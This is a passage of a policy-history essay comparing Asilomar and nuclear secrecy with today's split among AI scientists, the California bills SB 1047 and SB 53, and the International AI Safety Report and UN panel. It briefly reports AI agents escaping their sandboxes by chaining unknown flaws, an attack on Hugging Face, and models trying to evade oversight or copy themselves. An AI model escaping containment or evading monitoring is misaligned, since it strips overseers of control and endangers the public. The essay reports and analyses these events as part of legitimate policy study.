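The international meeting opened at Asilomar on 24 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (1975). Berg had the final say on whom to invite. The organizers also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, which made agreement easier.

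Even so, the scientists quarreled. A working group on plasmids proposed detailed rules for many classes of experiment. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the rules would become law. Anderson asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had ever handled germs that could cause an epidemic, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. Watson then called for an end to the pause without the categorical restrictions the group wanted. Maxine Singer, one of the organizers, asked what had changed in the six months since Watson had helped start the pause.

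Others wanted more caution. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, refused to sign his working group's report and wrote his own, saying that experiments with animal viruses should wait for safer methods. An activist group, Science for the People, sent an open letter asking for the pause to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed the letter.

The British biologist Sydney Brenner did the most to find a way forward. He wanted researchers to use bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. This "biological containment" would add to the protection from sealed cabinets and filtered air. Suppose a laboratory grows a trillion bacteria and its physical barriers let one in a million escape. If all the escaped bacteria can survive, there will be a million of them outside. If only one in 100 million can survive, the expected number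 is

10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01.

Some participants stayed up that night and by morning had designed a safer virus on paper. People who disagreed about the danger could all accept Brenner's idea, because it let the work go on and would sharply reduce the risk, however large that risk had been.

AI developers have no containment method as good. Multiplying the two probabilities of failure works only if the barriers fail independently. Bacteria do not look for ways around barriers, but OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes in July 2026 by finding several unknown flaws and combining them.

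On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that they could be sued if their experiments hurt someone, and that the Labor Department might regulate their laboratories. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to unite and show the world that they could finish what they had begun. So some of their unity came from fear of outside control rather than a shared view of the risk.

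The organizers spent that night drafting a statement. The next morning Brenner asked for a vote on whether work should proceed with appropriate safeguards now that "the pause is over", and an overwhelming majority voted yes. Berg called the final vote on the whole statement just before lunch, as people were starting to leave. Cohen protested that he could not support a text without seeing its wording.

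Richard Roberts, a biologist from Cold Spring Harbor, counted about four hands against, including those of Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Two other participants later recalled voting no, which would make at least five. Later accounts often name fewer dissenters. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) mentions only Lederberg and Watson.

The minority at Asilomar was very small, at four or five of the 134 participants, not counting journalists. But the vote was to resume most of the research, so the majority was agreeing to end a pause and accept conditions. People who cite Asilomar as a model for stopping AI are really thinking of the July 1974 letter, which eleven people signed.

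On 28 February, the day after the vote, NIH's new advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, and researchers who broke them risked losing their grants. Private companies did not have to follow them.

The argument then spread to the public. City councils and members of Congress proposed laws to restrict the research, and some scientists joined those who wanted to stop it. According to Distillations magazine, Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". In 1977 specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and NIH substantially relaxed its rules from the end of 1978.

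LeCun could fairly cite Asilomar as a case of experts fearing a disaster that never came. Fredrickson argues against judging the conference by what people learned afterward, and he is right that the biologists could not have known in 1975 that no disaster would come. They could also find out safely, by testing weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories before trying anything riskier. Bengio's main worry about AI is that people may not be able to learn in such small steps.

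### Comparing the cases with AI

In her case study of Asilomar, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, considers the size of the field, commercial involvement and legal liability. These and similar factors distinguish the successes from the failures better than how united the scientists were.

| Case | Who had to agree | Open dissent | Money at stake | Cost of pausing | Who could enforce it |
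|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Fermi and Joliot | Funding for French work on nuclear power | Credit for discoveries | Nobody |
| Fission results, 1940 | American physicists and journal editors | Some skepticism; Fermi was reluctant | Little | Later publication | Journal editors |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Truman and, for a lasting halt, Stalin | Teller, Lawrence and two of five commissioners | Government spending, but no commercial market | A possible Soviet lead | Truman, in the United States only |
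| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Leading laboratories in about 13 countries | Protests in 1974; four or five votes in 1975 | No products yet | About seven months for some experiments | NIH, through its grants |
| Advanced AI, 2026 | Every company and country able to build it | LeCun, Ng and others | Billions of dollars for a single start-up | Later benefits and ground lost to rivals | No single body |

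An agreement that one defector can ruin is harder to keep when it has more parties. If each of n laboratories has a 95 percent chance of keeping a pact, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95ⁿ, or about 60 percent for 10 laboratories and 0.6 percent for 100. In practice the decisions are not independent, because each laboratory watches the others. For example, the Columbia physicists released their papers in 1939 once Joliot had refused.

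Money can make agreement harder still. The published summary of the 1975 meeting, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), notes that the new techniques had not yet been put to practical use, but that soon changed. Stanford had applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. If Berg had called for a pause five years later, he would have had to persuade investors as well as professors. AI researchers are in that position now, with AMD paying billions of dollars for Fei-Fei Li's start-up alone.

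### What unity did and did not contribute

Unity helped most in 1974, when the people who agreed were the ones who could do the dangerous experiments. An appeal from eleven of the field's leading figures, including the inventors of the method, was hard for anyone else to defy. Agreement at Asilomar also gave NIH a text it could adopt the next day. A few eminent dissenters, including Watson and Lederberg, could not prevent that, but NIH would have had a much harder decision if they had persuaded half the participants.

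Unity accomplished much less when scientists were only advising someone with other priorities, as Oppenheimer's committee was in 1949. It was not essential in 1940, when Breit got the journals to cooperate before physicists had settled their differences over secrecy. In both successful cases, the 1940 secrecy effort and Asilomar, scientists already depended on an editor or a funder who could turn an imperfect agreement into a rule.

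Hinton, Bengio and LeCun also disagree more deeply than the biologists did. At Asilomar, Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with absolutely no hazard, and Fredrickson records no one saying yes. Lederberg and Watson objected mainly to the severity of the rules. LeCun and Ng reject the danger that most worries Hinton, so a compromise on how strict safeguards should be would not settle the dispute. Compromise might work better on misuse, which more of the skeptics take seriously.

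For the anniversary of the conference, the Science History Institute's podcast *Distillations* retold the story in *Science, Interrupted* (2025), and scientists returned to Asilomar that February for a meeting at which the use of AI in biotechnology was one of the main themes. AI in biotechnology is a narrower subject than superintelligence and much closer to the problem of 1975, because many of the researchers still depend on public grants and need physical laboratories to make anything dangerous. The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, by contrast, covered all of advanced AI, and no funding agency was prepared to turn them into rules.

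Joliot told Szilard in April 1939 that he accepted the idea of an agreement, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory that might take up the research. AI companies now say much the same about one another. Breit avoided this problem by going to the few editors whom all American physicists needed in order to publish. The closest equivalent in AI may be the makers of advanced chips, which is one reason Bengio and Russell want controls built into the hardware. But a chip company could lose many sales by cooperating, while an editor lost almost nothing by holding back a paper on uranium. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the best-known of these companies, also thinks Hinton's warnings have no scientific basis.

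## What the public split did to the first campaigns for restraint

Unlike the biologists of 1974, the AI researchers who called for restraint in 2023 and 2024 mostly had to persuade companies, voters and politicians. Equally famous researchers were telling those same people to ignore the calls. Experiments on climate policy suggest that such disagreement lowers public support, though usually modestly. Most Americans supported the early AI campaigns anyway. The split had a more visible effect in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in September 2024 and chose one of its scientific critics as an adviser, but he also had economic and political reasons for the veto.

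### What people conclude when experts disagree

*Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment that varied what 1,000 Americans were told about how far scientists agreed on an environmental problem. Hearing that even a small minority of scientists were skeptical made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about scientists' views, apparently because they assumed that scientists agreed. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that a stronger consensus wouldn't increase support unless the skeptics fell almost silent.

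If that held for AI, LeCun could do a lot of damage to Hinton's cause almost single-handedly. A later experiment suggests a more gradual effect. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked 847 Americans how strongly they would believe in human-caused climate change if 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed on it. On a scale from 0 to 100,

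change in belief ≈ 0.24 × change in the percentage of scientists who agree.

A fall in agreement from 97 to 90 percent would therefore lower belief by less than 2 points, and a fall from 97 to 50 percent would lower it by about 11. Each participant answered for all five levels, which may have encouraged them to make their answers look consistent. They also rated their belief in a fact, whereas Aklin and Urpelainen measured support for a policy.

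Responses varied a lot around the average. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 percent, belief fell for 54 percent of participants. Some people seem to take near-unanimity as a sign of bias. Greater agreement also made scientists in the majority seem more skilled, and Orchinik and colleagues attribute up to about 40 percent of the total effect to such judgments about the scientists. People who see famous AI researchers contradict one another might therefore trust all of them less, including those who say there is nothing to fear.

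Most research in this area tests what happens when people learn that scientists agree, rather than that they disagree. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combines 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. It measures effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A single message about the consensus had an effect of 0.55 on how much agreement people thought there was, but only 0.12 on whether they believed the scientists. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

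The evidence on support for policy is less consistent. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) pools nine studies with 12,975 participants and finds that messages about the scientific consensus increase support for public action on climate change. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), which covers 10,527 people, the message corrected many misperceptions about what scientists think, with an effect of 0.47, and slightly increased belief in climate change. But its abstract reports no direct effect on support for public action.

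The two results can both be right. In the 2025 analysis's model, a message first changes what people think scientists believe, then what they themselves believe and worry about, and finally what they support. Suppose the message has an effect of 0.5 at the first step, and each of the next two steps passes on a third of the effect that reaches it. The effect on support is then 0.5 × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 0.06, which a single study could easily miss.

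### How far this applies to AI

Climate campaigners can tell people that about 97 percent of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change, a figure most people underestimate. AI campaigners have no similar figure. In AI Impacts' latest survey, about half the researchers who replied saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and about half saw a smaller chance. Reporting that result honestly might reassure some people and frighten others. The result also describes opinions about a future event, and people may reasonably expect less agreement about that than about a measured fact.

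Few members of the public see such percentages. People are more likely to see Hinton in one interview and LeCun in the next, or both on the same program, which makes the field look evenly divided regardless of what most researchers think.

Nobody seems to have run a direct equivalent of these experiments on AI, in which randomly chosen groups are told that different shares of AI scientists fear a catastrophe. The closest is a casual survey described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, in which members of the American public read arguments that AI is dangerous and estimated the risk. The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, was the least effective at raising their estimates. A reader commenting on the results at AI Impacts pointed out that people who also read counterarguments became less worried rather than more.

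This suggests that opposing arguments matter, but it doesn't show what an opposing expert adds to them. The weak result for expert opinion also casts some doubt on the theory that LeCun's dissent badly hurt the campaigns. If expert authority persuades few people in the first place, a dissenting expert has less support to take away.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023 asked every major developer to join a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, and asked governments to impose one if the companies didn't agree quickly. During the pause, developers would write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. Bengio, Russell and Hopfield signed, as did Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

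The three Turing laureates took different positions on the pause. Bengio supported it. Hinton shared his fears but thought a pause was unrealistic, and did not sign. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise, and on 7 April he and Andrew Ng argued against it in a live online discussion. The campaign therefore lacked united support even among people who were alarmed.

No leading company announced a pause in response. LeCun's signature probably would not have changed this, because the companies were racing one another and nobody could punish them for continuing. Musk had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, earlier the same month.

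The public was more receptive. Rethink Priorities, a research organization associated with effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023. It told them that some technology leaders had signed the letter and others disagreed. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed one. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support with three other wordings.

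Support for the pause was 7 to 10 points lower in Rethink Priorities' poll, which mentioned the dissenters, than in YouGov's, but the mention may not explain the gap. One of YouGov's wordings also included a short statement of opposition, and it got 60 percent support, about the same as the others. Rethink Priorities also wrote "some" leaders where one of YouGov's wordings had said more than 1,000, and it recruited participants from a different online pool. The polls suggest that awareness of dissent reduced support by 10 points at most, and perhaps not at all.

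The support wasn't very deep. In the same poll, 72 percent of people said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life. Only 4 percent chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 percent chose nuclear war. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) attributes such results to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their own experience. People would have these tendencies even if LeCun had agreed with Hinton.

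### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety tried a different approach on 30 May 2023 with its *Statement on AI Risk*, which said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and proposed no policy. Hinton could therefore sign it alongside Bengio, and so could the heads of companies that had ignored the pause letter, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei.

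LeCun, Ng and Fei-Fei Li did not sign. LeCun replied that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as intelligent as a dog. Two weeks later he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). The same article reported that many chief executives had said in a survey that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years.

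The idea spread despite his objections. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a 2023 national poll in which 70 percent of Americans agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, though only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed in another survey. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, acknowledging that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but they did not agree to any limits on its development.

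Experts can get politicians' attention without being unanimous. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) describes a field experiment on AI policy in which sending American state legislators expert information increased their engagement by 28 percent compared with a control group, and sending them stories increased it by 34 percent. But getting a politician to read about a problem is much easier than getting a vote against a powerful industry, and the experiment did not test whether a message from opposing experts would cancel the effect.

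### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The audience voted before and after the debate.

At the start of the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion and 33 percent disagreed. Munk Debates (2023), the organizer, says that only 3 percent changed their opinions. Global Nerdy, a technology blog, says that LeCun and Mitchell's side gained 4 percent and so won, since the Munk Debates award victory to the side that gains votes. Rounding could account for the difference.

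More than 3 percent of the audience may have changed their minds, because the 3-point shift is a net figure. If 10 percent moved toward LeCun and 7 percent toward Bengio, for example, 17 percent would have switched sides. But after LeCun and Mitchell had a whole evening to make their case, almost two-thirds of the audience were still convinced of the threat. Ticket buyers had probably followed the subject already, which would make them harder to persuade.

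Newcomers may be easier to influence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event at which 60 percent of those with little previous knowledge raised their estimate of the risk, and none lowered it. The group was tiny. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 512 to 1, which is 2⁹, so presumably about nine of 15 people raised their estimates. Among the few self-described experts, the only changes were downward. The first expert people hear on the subject may therefore influence them more than later disagreement does, though neither event was a controlled experiment.

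### The joint statement on openness

LeCun's side got its own joint statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, and LeCun and Ng were among those who signed it. The signatories wrote that openness, transparency and broad access were needed to reduce AI's current and future harms. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

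The statement was more moderate than LeCun's posts. Its signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, and did not claim that catastrophe was impossible. A week earlier, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and others had released a paper calling for government oversight of the most powerful systems, and *Science* published it the following May. Ministers at Bletchley therefore had two sets of advice from eminent scientists. The two were partly compatible, because a government could require companies to test dangerous models and still protect the publication of harmless ones.

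The argument for openness had practical consequences that the denial of extinction risk did not. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended that the government monitor the risks. Companies and many other researchers had also argued for this, so LeCun was not solely responsible. But the argument for openness gave politicians a reason not to impose restrictions without having to decide whether machines might take over. The same issue came up in California.

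### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) in training. About 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take almost four months to do this many. The bill also covered some expensive modifications of such models.

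Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or help cause a "critical harm", and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and comparable harm from a model acting with little human supervision.

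Someone who thinks LLMs will never seek power could still support most of the bill, since much of it concerned misuse. The bill was also closer to Bengio's argument than to the pause letter, because it let development continue but placed duties on companies both before training and before release.

Wiener weakened the bill in August after talks with Anthropic and others. He dropped a state agency that would have overseen developers, as well as criminal penalties for lying to it. He also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", which courts already apply in negligence cases. The state's attorney general could still sue, but mostly when harm had occurred or was imminent.

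### The scientists' campaign over the bill

On 7 August 2024 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and described its requirements as light. Hinton separately called the bill a sensible way to balance AI's promise against its risks.

Li had published an article against it in Fortune the previous day. She argued that developers can't foresee every use of their models, so the bill would punish them for what other people did. She also feared that a compulsory "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on open models, and that universities would suffer because they depend on such models. She called the size threshold arbitrary and pointed out that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

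Some of these criticisms were stronger than others. Wiener had already limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, so nobody would have had to delete a university's downloaded copy. Very few universities could spend $100 million on training, but universities could have suffered indirectly if Meta had decided that publishing its largest models was too risky. Developers would also have had to consider what other people could turn a model into, which is harder to control once its weights are public. Bengio answered Li in Fortune nine days later, arguing that the bill would protect consumers and innovation.

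Ng wanted legislators to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can power a blender, an electric car or a guided bomb. A motor manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will use its motors to build a bomb. That is a fair objection to unlimited liability, but the bill only required developers to take reasonable care, and they can test a model for some dangerous abilities before they sell it.

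LeCun wrote on X that regulating research and development would have "apocalyptic consequences on the AI ecosystem". He said that the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk, and that the vast majority of researchers dismissed that risk as nonsense or at least premature. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had already given reason to doubt that most researchers dismissed the risk. Legislators who read only LeCun's posts would have greatly overestimated how isolated Hinton and Bengio were.

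Both sides had financial backers. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill, had invested in Li's start-up, World Labs. The Center for AI Safety relied on donors who were worried about AI. Neither fact makes the arguments wrong, but politicians who described these people simply as independent scientists left out their financial ties.

### Newsom's veto

The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In late August both houses passed the amended version by about three to one, so opposition had grown over the summer. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

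In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because a smaller specialized model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

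Newsom's point about small models is only partly convincing. A small model designed to help with viruses could well be dangerous, but a law can start with the largest models and add others later. Newsom also complained that the bill burdened innovation, and covering more models would have added to that burden.

He wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and he did not adopt LeCun's view that the danger was imaginary. The same day, he announced that three experts would help the state develop workable safeguards: Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist and dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

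### Whether the split changed the outcome

Li's criticism reached people whose opinion mattered to Newsom. On 16 August Nancy Pelosi, former speaker of the US House of Representatives, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li as California's leading AI scholar. Newsom's complaints about the threshold and the lack of attention to particular uses closely resemble Li's and Ng's. On 17 September he said at a conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. Choosing Li as an adviser allowed him to reject a bill that two Turing laureates supported and still say he was listening to science, which would have been harder if she had endorsed it.

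But Newsom had shown reluctance well before Li and Bengio published their articles. In May he warned that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it regulated AI too heavily, although he also noted that its inventors were asking for regulation. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked him to veto it. The companies pay taxes and employ people in the state, and they could warn him that they or their investors might go elsewhere.

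Newsom had also sided with technology companies when famous scientists weren't publicly disagreeing. In 2023 and 2024, he vetoed bills that would have required a trained person to ride in heavy self-driving trucks. But he signed 17 bills on generative AI in the month before the SB 1047 veto, so he was willing to regulate the industry when the rules were narrower or the costs lower.

The evidence suggests that industry and politics mainly drove Newsom's veto, and that the scientists' split made it easier to defend. He might well have vetoed the bill even if LeCun, Li and Ng had stayed silent, because the companies' lawyers could have made the same arguments about thresholds and open models. Nobody can rule out that Li tipped the balance, though, since a governor who is close to undecided may need only one respected voice on each side to feel free to choose.

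The opponents of SB 1047 did not need to win the scientific argument about an AI takeover to have influence. LeCun denied the danger most strongly, but Newsom's veto message repeated none of his distinctive arguments. Li's objections were more useful to the opponents because they concerned the design of the law. Even if Hinton and Bengio had persuaded Newsom that AI might escape human control, he could still have thought SB 1047 was the wrong response.

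Their campaign also had some effect. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, and Anthropic said after the amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The bill reached Newsom's desk despite heavy lobbying against it. But legislators needed two-thirds of each house to override Newsom's veto, and the Assembly had passed the bill with fewer votes than that.

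### The narrower law of 2025

Newsom's advisers published their final report in June 2025. They recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders verify their claims, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of incidents. Wiener used these ideas in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

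| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Before training | Safety plan, security and a means of shutdown | No equivalent requirement |
| Before release | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model |
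| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Optional |
| Reporting incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Largest fines | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing could have faced a fine of $10 million for a first serious violation. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to its main duties. SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it.

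Li, Chayes and Cuéllar welcomed the law in a joint statement as a step toward the principles in their report. Li had helped to defeat the first bill, and she also helped to make the second acceptable. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. But the companies had much less to lose from SB 53 and fought it less hard, so its passage doesn't prove that the first bill failed because scientists disagreed.

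The outcome fits the argument of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which urges the research conference to look for common ground. The paper argues that researchers who disagree about long-term risks can still agree on better measurement and on procedures for reducing uncertainty. Li could support public reporting without accepting Hinton's estimate of the risk, and Bengio could support it without giving up his own.

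Such common ground may leave out the measures that the alarmed scientists consider essential. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it kills or injures someone. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether the law required OpenAI to report it. SB 53 also does not let the state stop a company from training or releasing a model that the company's own published assessment describes as dangerous.

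## Speaking through panels and joint statements in 2025 and 2026

Newsom could choose among eminent scientists because they spoke to him separately and disagreed. That would be harder for a politician if one body spoke for the whole field. The International AI Safety Report and a United Nations scientific panel now try to do so, and Bengio has a leading role in both. Some critics of the extinction warnings took part in the Safety Report. Neither body recommends policies, but Hinton and Bengio have also joined appeals that do, without LeCun. The US government declined to back the latest Safety Report and voted against the UN panel's members. In September 2026 President Trump refused to slow AI down and instead signed a voluntary agreement with the companies.

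### What gives a group of experts authority

The political scientist Peter Haas explained how groups of experts influence governments in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). He argued that leaders who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to people who can tell them what causes it and what to do. He called a network of such people an epistemic community. Its members are recognized experts, and they share four things:

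- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
- standards for judging evidence
- a policy aim

One of Haas's cases was the ozone layer. Scientists and officials who agreed that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone helped bring about the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited those gases.

An epistemic community doesn't have to include a whole profession, but Hinton and LeCun disagree about causes, which are what governments most need experts to explain. A group that includes both men can't offer a shared account of how AI might escape control. Leaving LeCun out makes a shared account possible, but then anyone who dislikes the group's advice can point to his absence.

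### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned a scientific assessment of advanced AI, and Bengio became its chair. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, along with the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine are among the 29. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed.

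The advisers whom governments nominated to the Safety Report gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments approve the summaries of reports line by line and so find it hard to disown them later. Bengio's writers avoided that kind of bargaining, but without it, governments that nominate advisers aren't committed to the report and can ignore all of its findings.

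More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the Safety Report. Hinton, Russell, Andrew Yao and Arvind Narayanan were senior advisers. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on "AI as Normal Technology", was in the writing group. Meta and Hugging Face were among the companies that reviewed a draft. LeCun, Ng, Li and Melanie Mitchell are not named as contributors or reviewers. They may have declined, or Bengio may not have asked them. The report had help from skeptics who expect AI to spread slowly, but not from the best-known people who call the extinction warnings absurd.

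A critic could also object to Bengio's role, since he has ultimate responsibility for the text and it includes among possible remedies a predictor that does not act, which he founded LawZero to build. But the text's claims are more cautious than his later public remarks about humanity "losing control" of AI. The February edition concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control.

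### How the Safety Report records disagreement

The 2025 edition stated that experts' opinions on loss of control varied greatly. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition explains more clearly why they differ. Bengio and his colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control:

- AI systems become able to undermine human control, for example by evading oversight and carrying out long plans.
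- They tend to use those abilities in harmful ways.
- People deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so.

Most of the arguments between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun concern the first two conditions. LeCun doubts that LLMs will become capable enough, and he expects guardrails to prevent harmful behavior in the systems that do. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize the third condition more, because people decide what an agent may access. An agent that manages a company's cloud servers has many more chances to copy itself than one that answers customers' questions. Someone who thinks Hinton is wrong about machines' motives could still support limits on what agents can access.

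The Safety Report doesn't say how many experts hold each view or which side has the better evidence. It concludes that the likelihood of loss of control is uncertain but that the consequences could be extremely severe. Ministers could cite that conclusion to support either strict rules or waiting.

Bengio and his colleagues also narrowed the report's scope. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition leaves these mostly to other bodies, including the UN panel. This made more room for the newest dangers but removed some of the harms that critics like Timnit Gebru think should come first. A section on human autonomy only partly covers Russell's slow route to losing control, in which people hand their work and decisions to machines.

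An annual report also dates quickly. The 2026 edition, which used evidence published before December 2025, found that when models tried to evade control in laboratories, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. That finding was reasonable at the time, and July's attack on Hugging Face was not a loss of control in the report's sense, because OpenAI regained control. But a minister who relied on the February text in August would have had an outdated idea of what agents could do.

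The Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may adopt useless rules, and if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Bengio himself favors precaution, but the report's mandate does not let him recommend it there.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed 40 members for three years from 12 February 2026. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The list was approved by 117 countries, while the United States and Paraguay voted against it and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and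 Asia voted in favor.

The American delegation said the panel went far beyond the UN's mandate and competence. One of its diplomats, Lauren Lovelace, said "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", the Inquirer reported. Both objections are to the UN's role, and a government could make them even if it agreed with Hinton about the danger.

Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two members from the United States and two from China, but neither Hinton nor LeCun. Bengio and two other members, the German computer scientist Bernhard Schölkopf and his Brazilian colleague Teresa Ludermir, also worked on the 2026 Safety Report. By Goldman's standard, agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement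 between two unconnected groups would be.

Before the panel started work, Britain urged the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. The preliminary report, published on 1 July, expresses "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point in it. That rule is sensible for 40 people from many fields, but readers can't tell from it whether two members or twenty doubt a particular warning.

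The panel covers far more than loss of control, including child safety, human rights and unequal access to AI. Its summary says that people lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and that science cannot guarantee that agents will follow instructions. This comes close to the second premise of Bengio's argument for precaution. At the launch, Bengio went a little further and said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). LeCun could accept the panel's finding about present systems and reply that his design will solve the problem.

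| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Leadership | Bengio | Bengio and Ressa |
| Experts | More than 100 contributors | 40 members |
| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable AI | Benefits and risks of AI in general |
| US position in 2026 | Declined to back it | Voted against the list of members |
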